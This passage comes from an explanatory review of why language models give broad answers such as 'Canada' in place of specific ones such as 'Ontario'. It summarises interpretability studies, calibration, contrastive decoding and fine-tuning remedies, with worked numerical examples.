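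A third possibility is that the model does too little computation before answering, since even a meaningless string of "Let me think." led to some right answers. Later training could also contribute, because learning new facts may make stored ones harder to retrieve.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to look at which wrong answers replace the stored ones. Kang and Choi compared GPT-J's errors with co-occurrence counts, but did not check whether the model encoded the right answers. Calderon and colleagues did check this, but did not compare the errors with counts, and could not have done so for GPT-5 or Gemini, whose training text is not public. Researchers could do both with an open model such as OLMo 2. If frequency suppresses stored answers, the names that replace them should co-occur with the subject more often than the right answers do, and more often than other plausible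 wrong names do. If the model only learned the facts weakly, its errors on them should look much like its errors on facts it never learned.

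## What happens inside the network when the common answer wins?

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector for each token in the prompt, and every layer adds to each vector. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, using several attention heads that can each read from different tokens. The rest of the layer, called the MLP, works on each token's vector separately and consists of thousands of small units called neurons.

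After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the end of the prompt with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token *a* a score $z_a$, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

If "Canada" scores one point more than "Ontario", it is about 2.7 times as probable. Because each layer only adds to the vectors, researchers can estimate how much of a token's score came from a particular head or MLP.

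### The subject and the wording each add to the score

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, made such estimates for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "The Colosseum is in the country of". Earlier research had found that MLPs look up many facts about a subject at the last token of its name, before the model has read what the prompt asks. (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) even lists single neurons tied to places such as Canada and Florence, all in the first few layers.) Chughtai and colleagues studied what happens next, at the end of the prompt, and found four kinds of contribution:

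- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read from "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, largely the same ones for every subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLPs at the last token also raise many countries, without favoring the right one.

"Italy" wins because it gains from both the subject and the wording. Most of the components could not produce the right answer alone.

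Subject heads can also raise the scores of answers that the prompt does not ask for. When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball". Leakage, in which sentences on other matters affect the answer, needs something like this. The prompt's wording usually corrects for it, since relation heads do not raise "basketball" when the prompt asks for a country.

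The wording "is located in" would correct less, because both "Ontario" and "Canada" fit it. The table gives invented contributions to their scores.

| Candidate | From "Toronto" | From "is located in" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Canada | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Australia | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The subject pushes the model towards "Ontario", but the wording pushes it more strongly towards "Canada", so it answers "Canada". This would fit the S-TEST results, in which models leaned heavily towards the broader location when the researchers hid the subject. It would not explain why the wording pushes models towards countries. Writers may name the country more often (usage), or one country may cover many provinces (pooling).

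Chughtai and colleagues used prompts that specify the level of detail, so they did not study competition between a common answer and a more specific one. They also did not count co-occurrences. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, so their results describe how recall works when it mostly succeeds.

A model can promote several true answers at once, making each more likely to be its output. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied requests with more than one answer, such as listing the cities of a country. The models first promoted all the answers and then suppressed those they had already given. A model might promote "Ontario" and "Canada" together in the same way, but the city example doesn't show this, because the cities are all at the same level of detail.

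### Telling recall from heuristics and guesses

When a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", the answer may come from a stored fact about her birthplace or from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* to argue that a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. They collected completions from GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models and sorted them into four groups.

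To count as exact recall, an answer had to be correct and among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same fact. The subject also had to be fairly popular on Wikipedia, and neither its name nor the wording could suggest the answer on its own. The heuristics examples used invented subjects, which the model could not have learned about, and answers that were just as consistent across wordings. An answer counted as a guess if its subject was obscure and it made the top three for only one wording. The last group was ordinary text that didn't call for a fact.

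They then blocked attention from the end of the prompt to other tokens, nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the completion fell. The table gives approximate results for GPT-2 XL.

| Kind of completion | Fall after blocking the subject | Fall after blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15 to 45% |
| Guess | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic | None | 20% |
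| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Recall depended mostly on the subject, while guesses depended on both the subject and the wording. When the wording alone suggested the answer, blocking the subject made that answer more likely.

Saynova and colleagues also separated the groups using causal tracing. They added noise to the subject, which lowered the probability of the answer, and then restored the model's internal states one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. For exact recall, the MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token mattered most. For guesses and ordinary text, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more. A small classifier given these measurements identified the right group 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

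Averaging results across examples can hide these differences. When only a third of the examples were exact recall, the combined result still looked like recall. Saynova and colleagues also checked 1,209 prompts from a dataset that earlier studies had used to locate facts in models, and found that 510 might involve heuristics.

GPT-2 XL's second choice for "Haydn Bendall is originally from" was "England", and the expected answer was Essex, which is in England. Saynova and colleagues list this as a guess, next to "Ohio" for a man from Philadelphia. Pooling would produce a true but broad answer like "England" if the model had stored that Bendall was English but not which county he came from. His name could also have led the model to "England". Separating true but broad guesses from false guesses, and blocking the subject for each, would show whether the broad ones rely more on stored information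 about the person.

### Do associations and facts sit in different layers?

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* suggests that they do. The researchers fine-tuned three models (trained them further) on a small set of texts that conveyed 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions.

One version of the text stated each fact directly, in ten wordings, while the other only implied it. For example, a passage might assign a color to each of three cities, with green for Copperton, and then state that the capital of Andoria is green.

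To see what the models had learned, the researchers calculated two ratios:

$$\frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital of Andoria is})}{p(\text{another city} \mid \text{the capital of Andoria is})} \qquad \frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital of Andoria is not})}$$

A model that has learned the fact should have both ratios well above 1. After training on direct statements, the models had a high first ratio, but the second was close to 1, so they gave "Copperton" about the same probability with or without the word "not". After training on the indirect text, both ratios were high.

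The models trained on direct statements answered simple questions perfectly but did much worse on other tasks. The table gives their accuracy in percent. A two-step question might ask which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

| Model | Training text | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Direct | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Indirect | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
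| Llama 3 70B | Direct | 100 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Indirect | 97.5 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Direct | 100 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Indirect | 95.0 | 98.8 | 81.2 |

Some of this gap may come from practice with the question formats. The indirect passages make the model pick one city out of several, as multiple choice does, and they use "the capital of Andoria" to refer to a city, as the two-step questions do.

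To locate the new knowledge, the researchers reset the layers to their original parameters, one after another, and retested the models. Answers to simple questions depended on the middle layers after training on direct statements, but on the lowest third of the layers after training on the indirect text. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third in both cases. The researchers conclude that the middle layers hold co-occurrence statistics and the lower layers hold factual associations.

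The researchers used this finding to improve training on direct statements. After a first round, they reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained again on the same text. Llama 3 8B's multiple-choice score rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. Training only the lowest third from the start produced a score of only 51.2%, probably because the lower layers then learned the co-occurrence statistics themselves, according to the researchers. If so, where the network stores these statistics depends on which layers are trained.

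Saynova and colleagues found that exact recall depends on the middle layers, which also seems to conflict with this location, but the two studies measured different things. Resetting parameters shows where fine-tuning stored a new fact, while causal tracing shows which internal states a model uses to produce one it had already learned. An answer that depends on the middle layers is therefore not necessarily a product of co-occurrence.

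The direct statements are also a poor model of leakage. Copperton appears with Andoria only in sentences that give the fact, so the result is not evidence about incidental mentions. The result fits usage better, since the models learned which word usually completes a sentence but little else. If "Toronto is located in" works the same way, a model could learn "Canada" as the usual ending and still reason correctly about Ontario.

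### Frequent pairs get simpler representations

Co-occurrence may also affect the form in which a model represents a fact. For some relations, a single linear formula can stand in for most of what the network does between reading the subject and producing the answer:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the model's vector for the subject in a middle layer, and $\mathbf{o}$ is the final vector that produces the answer. The same $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ have to work for every subject, so one formula gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens.

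Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined when such formulas work. They fitted one formula for each of 24 relations, using eight examples per relation. They tested each formula by using it to edit vectors, for example changing the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would say he played the guitar, and counted how often the edits succeeded.

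The edits' success rate correlated with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training text (0.82). It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the answers alone (0.59). Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average passed about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The researchers also examined copies of the OLMo models saved during training, and found that it made little difference whether a relation reached that average early or late.

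A model can know facts that it doesn't represent in this way. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Edits succeeded for just 44% of these facts.

If "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than with "Ontario", the model might form a simple representation of a city's country before one of its province. It would then have the partial knowledge that pooling requires. But the thresholds are averages over whole relations, and Merullo and colleagues did not compare two answers about the same subject. Their co-occurrence counts, like others, can't separate leakage from ordinary learning.

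### How fine-tuning can teach a model to neglect the subject

The subject's contribution to the scores depends on how much attention the model gives the subject. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how fine-tuning can reduce that attention, so a model stops giving answers it still stores.

They begin with a transformer that has one layer and one attention head. A prompt has only two tokens, one for the subject and one for the question, such as "birthplace". Each token gives a fixed score to every possible answer. If the model puts a share $\alpha$ of its attention on the subject, the total score of an answer *a* is

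$$z(a) = \alpha\, v_{\text{subject}}(a) + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{question}}(a).$$

Ghosal and colleagues call the subject's score for the right answer the fact's salience, *S*. It measures how well the model has stored the fact. The question token has a favorite answer of its own, and *d* is the amount by which its score for that favorite exceeds its score for the right answer. The model is certain to answer wrongly when

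$$\alpha S < (1-\alpha)\, d.$$

Suppose the right answer is Detroit, but the question token gives London a score of 3 and Detroit a score of 1, so *d* is 2. If the fact has a salience of 6 and the subject adds nothing to London's score, the model answers "London" only when the subject gets less than 25% of its attention. With a salience of 3, that threshold rises to 40%. At 30% attention, the model would get the more salient fact right and the less salient one wrong, although it has stored both.

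Their first theorem generalizes this. It assumes that every possible answer to a question is right for at least one subject, that the question token doesn't score all answers equally, and that the model answers everything correctly when it divides its attention evenly. Under these conditions, some other division of attention makes at least one answer wrong, even though the stored scores stay the same.

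The theorem shows only that a harmful division exists, but another result shows how fine-tuning can lead to it. Each training example moves attention towards whichever token does more to raise the right answer. That token is the subject if the model has stored the fact well, but it may be the question token if the fact is stored poorly, in which case attention to the subject falls. Because all questions about birthplaces share the same question token, attention to the subject then falls for every person, including those whose birthplaces the model has stored well.

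Ghosal and colleagues also prove that salience grows with the number of times a fact appears in pretraining, as long as the subject doesn't appear too often in other contexts. That condition matters because, in this small model, the subject's scores depend on everything that has followed its name, whatever the question was, so text about other topics can compete with the fact.

To test the theory on Llama-7B, they used questions about countries, sports and occupations. For training, they kept only the questions whose answer was the most common one of its type ("USA", "soccer" or "actor"). They split these into a half about well-known subjects and a half about obscure ones, such as Edwin Wallock, whose occupation was "actor". Both halves had the same three answers. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail.

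Accuracy on these questions was 44.5% after fine-tuning on the well-known half and 37.4% after fine-tuning on the obscure half. The model trained on obscure subjects also paid less attention to the subject of the question, as the theory predicts. However, Ghosal and colleagues did not directly change the attention in Llama, so lower attention may not have caused all of the errors.

Fine-tuning Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on lesser-known facts lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10% on three ordinary sets of questions. On history questions, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after training on the half it knew best, 55.6% after training on the other half and 58.8% after training on everything. In the short-answer sets, the choice of training facts had little effect on accuracy for test questions about the most popular subjects and a larger effect for less popular ones. Training on a random half of the questions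 worked almost as well as training on the well-known half, so including some familiar facts seems to prevent most of the harm.

The generic answers in this study are common wrong answers, such as "actor" for someone who is not one. But a model that neglects the subject is much like the S-TEST models with the subject hidden. Fine-tuning on obscure facts might therefore make it output "Canada" more often, even if it still stores "Ontario". Nobody appears to have tested this. If it happened, the preference for "Canada" would come from the wording, through usage or pooling, and fine-tuning would only have strengthened it. "Canada" would not need to appear often with "Toronto".

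### Word frequency in the final scoring step

Some parts of the network favor frequent words whatever the prompt says. Just before the scoring step, GPT-2 and BERT add a fixed vector $\mathbf{b}$, called a bias, to the vector $\mathbf{h}$ that they have computed from the prompt. In GPT-2, the score of a word with the stored vector $\mathbf{w}_a$ is therefore

$$z_a = (\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}) \cdot \mathbf{w}_a = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{w}_a + \mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{w}_a.$$

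The last term does not depend on the prompt, so it gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this term closely follows word frequency. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between the term and a word's frequency in the training text was 0.78.

Removing the bias made rare words more probable and frequent words less so. It also increased the distance between each model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2 model, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the two largest. It roughly doubled in both sizes of BERT. Weakening the bias too much also made GPT-2 write more proper nouns and repeat itself more.

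A bonus of 0.5 points for "Canada" over "Ontario" would multiply the odds in favor of "Canada" by about 1.6. That could decide between them when their scores are otherwise close, but it isn't necessarily an error. Common words are more likely to come next, and the rest of the network can learn to offset the bonus where it misleads. The effect is small in the larger GPT-2 models, yet their predictions matched the word frequencies just as closely as the smallest model's did, so other parts of the network must account for most of that match.

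In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that help shift predictions toward common tokens. These "token frequency neurons" are in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models, and they raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is. Unlike the bias term, they respond to the prompt. In Pythia-410M, the less certain the model was about the next token, the closer its predictions were to the overall token frequencies.

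One of these neurons unexpectedly brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies when it is more active, making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. This may not directly support the co-occurrence explanation, because the average covers all tokens, including "the" and punctuation, and the pattern may not hold for place names.

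They also studied entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence while hardly changing how it ranks the tokens. Such a neuron could bring the probabilities of "Canada" and "Ontario" closer together. That would affect how often the model gives each answer when it samples, but would rarely change its answer under greedy decoding.

The bias and these neurons reflect how common a word is overall, so they don't fit neatly into one of the three routes. They could still add to pooling. When the model's prediction of the province is uncertain, they would shift it towards words that are common overall, which for places are usually the broader names.

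### Tracing "Canada" and "Ontario"

None of these studies traces how a broader answer outscores a specific one that the model has stored as the two pass through the network, though the tools to do so exist. Researchers could choose places whose province a model can name when asked directly, then measure how much the subject, the wording and the final bias each contribute to the difference between the scores of "Canada" and "Ontario".

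If most of the difference came from the wording, usage would be the likely cause, because pooling should matter little when the model knows the province. A large contribution from the subject would be harder to interpret. Heads that read from "Toronto" could raise "Canada" because of sentences about hockey, or because the model has learned from other sentences that Toronto is in Canada. The scores would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would also require changing the training text, as in the proposed experiment with invented towns.

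## What brings out the more specific answer?

Getting a model to answer "Ontario" instead of "Canada" can also show why it answered "Canada". If the cause is usage, rewording the question should be enough to get "Ontario", but if the cause is leakage or pooling, the model may respond to the new wording with the wrong province.

### Changing the prompt

The obvious change is to write "Toronto is located in the province of", but Huang and colleagues point out that this requires knowing that Toronto is a city and that Canada has provinces rather than states. They tried two changes to the S-TEST prompts that don't require such knowledge.

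One method was to put ten completed examples with specific answers before the prompt, as in "Melbourne is located in Victoria, Guangzhou is located in Guangdong, Toronto is located in". The other was to add a clause with a second gap, as in "John G. Bennett was born in ___, which is located in ___", and take the word in the first gap as the answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the specific answer ranked above the less specific one.

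| | Birthplace: original | Birthplace: examples | Birthplace: clause | Location: original | Location: examples | Location: clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60 | 81 | – | 48 | 50 | – |
| BERT-Base | 61 | 68 | 60 | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| BERT-Large | 57 | 66 | 82 | 42 | 50 | 54 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 54 | 65 | 63 | 50 | 36 | 55 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 42 | 71 | 89 | 43 | 42 | 66 |

The examples raised GPT-2's average over all five relations from 57 to 65%, but they did little for locations and made RoBERTa-Base much more likely to choose the broader location. The clause worked better for the masked models. It raised RoBERTa-Large's average from 59 to 75% and brought all four models above 50% on locations. The clause can't affect GPT-2, which reads from left to right and fills the gap before it reaches the clause.

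The second gap probably helps because it provides a place for the broader name, so the prompt no longer forces a choice between "Ontario" and "Canada". Neither change alters the model's parameters, so much of the preference must depend on the prompt. Adding the clause raised RoBERTa-Large's average from 37% to 58% when the prompt named no subject, a larger gain than when it named one, which also suggests that the prompt matters.

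A model's S-TEST score can rise because "Australia" becomes less probable, even if the model is no better at finding the right answer. Huang and colleagues therefore checked how often the specific answer was among a model's ten most probable words. Adding the clause changed this share by less than a percentage point for BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Large, and lowered it by about four points for BERT-Large. If the models had learned the specific answers and the original wording had only hidden them, the clause should have brought more of those answers into the top ten. It seems mainly to have made broader names less probable, in which case a model that hasn't reliably learned the province would have to guess.

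Examples did better by this measure, with a gain of 16 points for RoBERTa-Large and three for BERT-Large. But they can also lead a model to wrong answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four example facts before each LAMA question and tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Half of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only a quarter should have. It was most likely to overuse the last two example answers. Given the example that Melbourne is in Victoria, a model might therefore give the specific but wrong answer that Toronto is in Victoria too.

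### Dividing by how common an answer is

Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-3 favors words common in its training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia". They call this common token bias. On LAMA, the model often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

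Their remedy, contextual calibration, starts by measuring the bias. They replace the subject with something uninformative, as in "N/A was born in", and record the probability of each answer. They then use these probabilities to correct the model's answers to real questions. In the simplest version, the corrected score of an answer *a* is

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{p(a \mid \text{Toronto is located in})}{p(a \mid \text{N/A is located in})}.$$

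The next table applies this to invented probabilities.

| Candidate | After "Toronto is located in" | After "N/A is located in" | First divided by second | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.30 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Ontario | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.19 |
| Nunavut | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 40 | 0.002 |

Division reverses the model's preference and ranks "Ontario" above "Canada", but it ranks "Nunavut" above both, even though Toronto isn't there. "Nunavut" has such a low probability after the uninformative prompt that division gives it a high score even when its probability after the real prompt is tiny. Subtraction avoids this mistake but leaves "Canada" in first place. Zhao and colleagues report that subtraction worked better than division for open-ended answers, where the model can choose from about 50,000 tokens.

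Division should undo usage completely, at least in an ideal case. Suppose writers name the province in a share $u$ of sentences about a place's location and the country in the rest. Let $\pi_C$ be the share of those places that are in Canada, and $\pi_O$ the share in Ontario. For a model that matches the text and knows where Toronto is, the scores of "Canada" and "Ontario" are

$$\frac{1-u}{(1-u)\,\pi_C} = \frac{1}{\pi_C} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{u}{u\,\pi_O} = \frac{1}{\pi_O}.$$

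The writers' habits cancel out, and "Ontario" wins because fewer places are in Ontario than in Canada.

If the model has learned only that Toronto is in Canada, it gives "Ontario" a probability of $u\,\pi_O/\pi_C$. Dividing by $u\,\pi_O$ leaves $1/\pi_C$, which is also the score of "Canada" and of every other province. Under pooling, these answers therefore tie, and small errors in the probabilities decide between them. Division also doesn't remove leakage, because sentences that mention Canada beside Toronto raise the probability of "Canada" after the real prompt but hardly change it after "N/A is located in".

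On LAMA, calibration raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 14.0 to 22.7% and that of the 175-billion-parameter version from 23.5 to 30.1%. Putting one example fact in the prompt, without calibration, raised the larger model's accuracy to 48.9%. Adding calibration to that gained only 0.1 percentage points, and with eight examples calibration didn't help either model. Much of the apparent preference for common names may therefore have come from uncertainty about what kind of answer the prompt required. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the original errors were true but broader answers.

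### Competition between different wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use almost the same division but give a different reason for it. A model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an answer, so each wording gets only part of the total. When they asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher score than "Canada", but it scored "U.S. of A.", a rarer wording of the same correct answer, below "Canada".

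One method scores each answer by dividing its probability after the full question by its probability after a short, general prompt, such as the word "because" for questions about causes. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method came first or tied for first on 10 of 16 multiple-choice tests. On one set of science questions, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing questions about cause and effect. In the original version, the model scored "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" after "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scored "the bar closed" after each possible cause. Because the scored words are the same each time, different wordings can't compete. Plain probability did about as well on the reversed questions as division had done on the originals, and the researchers conclude that competition between wordings was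 the main problem.

Their figures support this only weakly. Averaged over eight models, reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability by 0.7 percentage points, while division raised it by 2.9 points on the original questions. Less natural phrasing in the reversed questions may explain some of the difference. Division may also help by correcting for common answers, whether or not they have competing wordings.

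Penalizing common answers can also make a model less accurate. On easy science questions, division lowered the largest model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the right answers were stock phrases, which are probable even without the question. Division raised accuracy from 40.2% to 45.5% on harder questions from the same exams, which simple search and word co-occurrence programs had both answered incorrectly.

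Holtzman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that competition could also make an uncertain model's output too generic. This idea is close to pooling. But their experiments gave the model a short list of answers, so it could choose a rare wrong name such as "Nunavut" only if that name was on the list.

### Hiding part of the prompt

The studies of knowledge overshadowing tested a related remedy, contrastive decoding, which looks for the part of the prompt that the model is neglecting. The 2025 version by Zhang and colleagues works in four steps:

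1. Hide a word in the prompt and compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. If they are similar in a particular way, the model may be neglecting that word.
2. Discard every candidate whose probability is less than 1% of the most probable candidate's.
3. For each remaining candidate, subtract the log probability without the word from the log probability with it.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest result.

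Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so hiding "Toronto" has much the same effect as replacing it with "N/A". The important addition is the cutoff. In the invented example, it would be 1% of 0.30, or 0.003, which removes "Nunavut" and lets "Ontario" win. (Candidates that are probable only with the full prompt get a slightly different adjustment.)

Researchers could also hide the wording "is located in" and keep the subject "Toronto". The subtraction would then remove the general association between Toronto and Canada, which is the source of leakage. If "Ontario" became the top answer only when they hid the wording, leakage would be a plausible cause of the original answer, but if it did so only when they hid the subject, usage or pooling would be more likely. The test would take little compute because it needs no retraining.

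Zhang and colleagues tested their method on questions where the popular answer is wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding and with their method.

| Task | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Give a proverb an unusual ending | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| Answer from a passage that contradicts stored knowledge | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Say when an invented event happened | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |

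These are large gains, but the first two tasks require a model to disregard what it has memorized, whereas answering "Ontario" requires it to recall a stored fact. The questions about invented events are closer to the "Ontario" case, because the models had learned the dates in fine-tuning.

An earlier version of the method, in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, reduced error rates by 11 to 39% relative to their original level, but they often remained high. For example, on questions about when events happened, with 100 popular facts for every rare one, Llama-2-7B's error rate fell from 70.5% to 52.4%. Repeating the neglected words in the prompt was less reliable and sometimes raised the error rate.

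### Fine-tuning on less predictable facts

Kang and Choi tried to train the preference for frequent pairs out of GPT-J. They ranked the facts in their fine-tuning set by the share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer, and removed the top 10, 30 or 50% for each relation. This left the facts that co-occurrence counts predict least well. As a comparison, they instead removed the same number of facts at random.

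With half the facts selectively removed, GPT-J got more of the rare facts in the original training set right than after random removal, but fewer of the frequent ones. On facts it had not seen in fine-tuning, the two versions did about equally well at every level of frequency. GPT-J seems to have memorized the facts it was shown. If it had a general tendency to choose names that often appear with the subject, training on facts that go against that tendency might have weakened it for new subjects too.

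Fine-tuning can change how specific a model's answers are. The best evidence comes from *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023). The paper tested T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that can fill a gap with several tokens, on 944 questions about birthplaces before and after fine-tuning it on other facts. In 115 cases, fine-tuning replaced a wrong place with the right one. In 90 of these, T5 named the correct country before fine-tuning, which was counted as wrong, and the correct city afterward.

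T5 first gave a true but broader answer and later produced the specific one, which is close to the behavior the co-occurrence explanation describes. The tested facts were not in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning can't have supplied the cities directly. It also didn't change how often each person appeared with a country in the pretraining text. The result best fits the usage explanation, since T5 may only have needed to learn that these questions called for a city.

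Some of the 90 answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that knows someone was born in England can guess "London" and often be right. Answers were about as common in this fine-tuning set as in the test, so T5 could also have learned which cities were good guesses. When Kazemi and colleagues used a different set, in which every answer to a relation was equally common, only 39 answers changed from the right country to the right city.

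But the second set also caused a new problem that Kazemi and colleagues call frequency shock, which could explain part of that drop. A pretrained model is more likely to answer "London" than "Baku". If both answers are equally common in the fine-tuning data, the model starts to give "Baku" too often and "London" too rarely. In their example, T5 first correctly gives Moscow as Marat Makhmutov's birthplace, then changes its answer to Baku.

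They measured this with ten rare places, such as Boise and Tirana. After fine-tuning, T5 named these places about six times as often, but the share of these answers that were right fell from 47.9% to 14.4%. For every 100 times the original model named one of the places, it was right about 48 times and wrong 52 times. The fine-tuned model would name them about 600 times and be right about 86 times and wrong 514 times, which is roughly ten times as many errors.

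On the birthplace questions, fine-tuning on the second set corrected 62 wrong answers but made 58 right answers wrong. London was the right answer to 19% of those 58 questions, but to only 6% of all the questions.

Two changes reduced the damage. Kazemi and colleagues mixed 15 ordinary pretraining examples into the training for each fact, which exposed T5 again to how often different names occur. They also averaged the fine-tuned model's scores with those of the original model prompted with a few examples. Together, these changes raised the share of correct answers among the rare places to 64.6%, and accuracy across all relations rose from 43.6% to 47.2%.

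### Asking for no more than the model can give

A more specific answer is more often wrong when the model's memory is weak. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* reports this trade-off in a model that names what an image shows. Both telling the model to "be specific" and ordinary fine-tuning made its answers more specific but less often correct. But the best of 64 attempts at an image was usually much more specific than a single attempt, so the model could often have done better. The researchers suspect that the model gives generic names because those names are more frequent in pretraining, but the 64 attempts don't test that explanation.

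One method adjusts the reward to each image. The model answers several times, and another language model grades each answer as wrong, generic, less specific or fully specific. Refusals get a separate grade. An answer earns the reward only if it is as specific as the best one. If the picture shows a golden-winged warbler and the best answer is "warbler", then "warbler" earns the reward and "bird" does not. If another answer gives the full name, "warbler" no longer earns it.

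This training method rewards a correct but broad answer only if none of the model's attempts was both correct and more specific. It therefore does not push a model that can only recognize a warbler to guess the species, although one lucky guess could still raise the standard for that image. For "Toronto is located in", the same rule would reward "Canada" only if none of the attempts was "Ontario". By contrast, the right-or-wrong reward used to bring out stored facts can favor a guess over a true but broader answer. The researchers trained the model only on birds, and its answers about other subjects became more specific without becoming less accurate.

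Whether a specific answer is worth the risk depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct province is worth 1 point, a correct country 0.5 and a wrong answer −1, and the model is 95% sure of the country. Answering "Canada" is worth 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.425 points on average. If *p* is the probability that "Ontario" is right, answering "Ontario" is worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so it is the better choice only when *p* is above about 71%. If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold falls to about 48%.

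Half a point for the country is an arbitrary value, but researchers have proposed ways to measure how much information a broader answer still contains. Goren and colleagues estimate how far a claim narrows down the people it could describe. "Born in London" rules out more people than "born in England", so it contains more information. Their method makes a text less specific, and they then compare how much information the text keeps with the share of its claims that are unsupported.

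*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) likewise proposes wording each claim as precisely as the evidence supports. It recommends reporting how much detail a system keeps as well as how often its claims have support, because a weak system could otherwise look trustworthy just by being vague.
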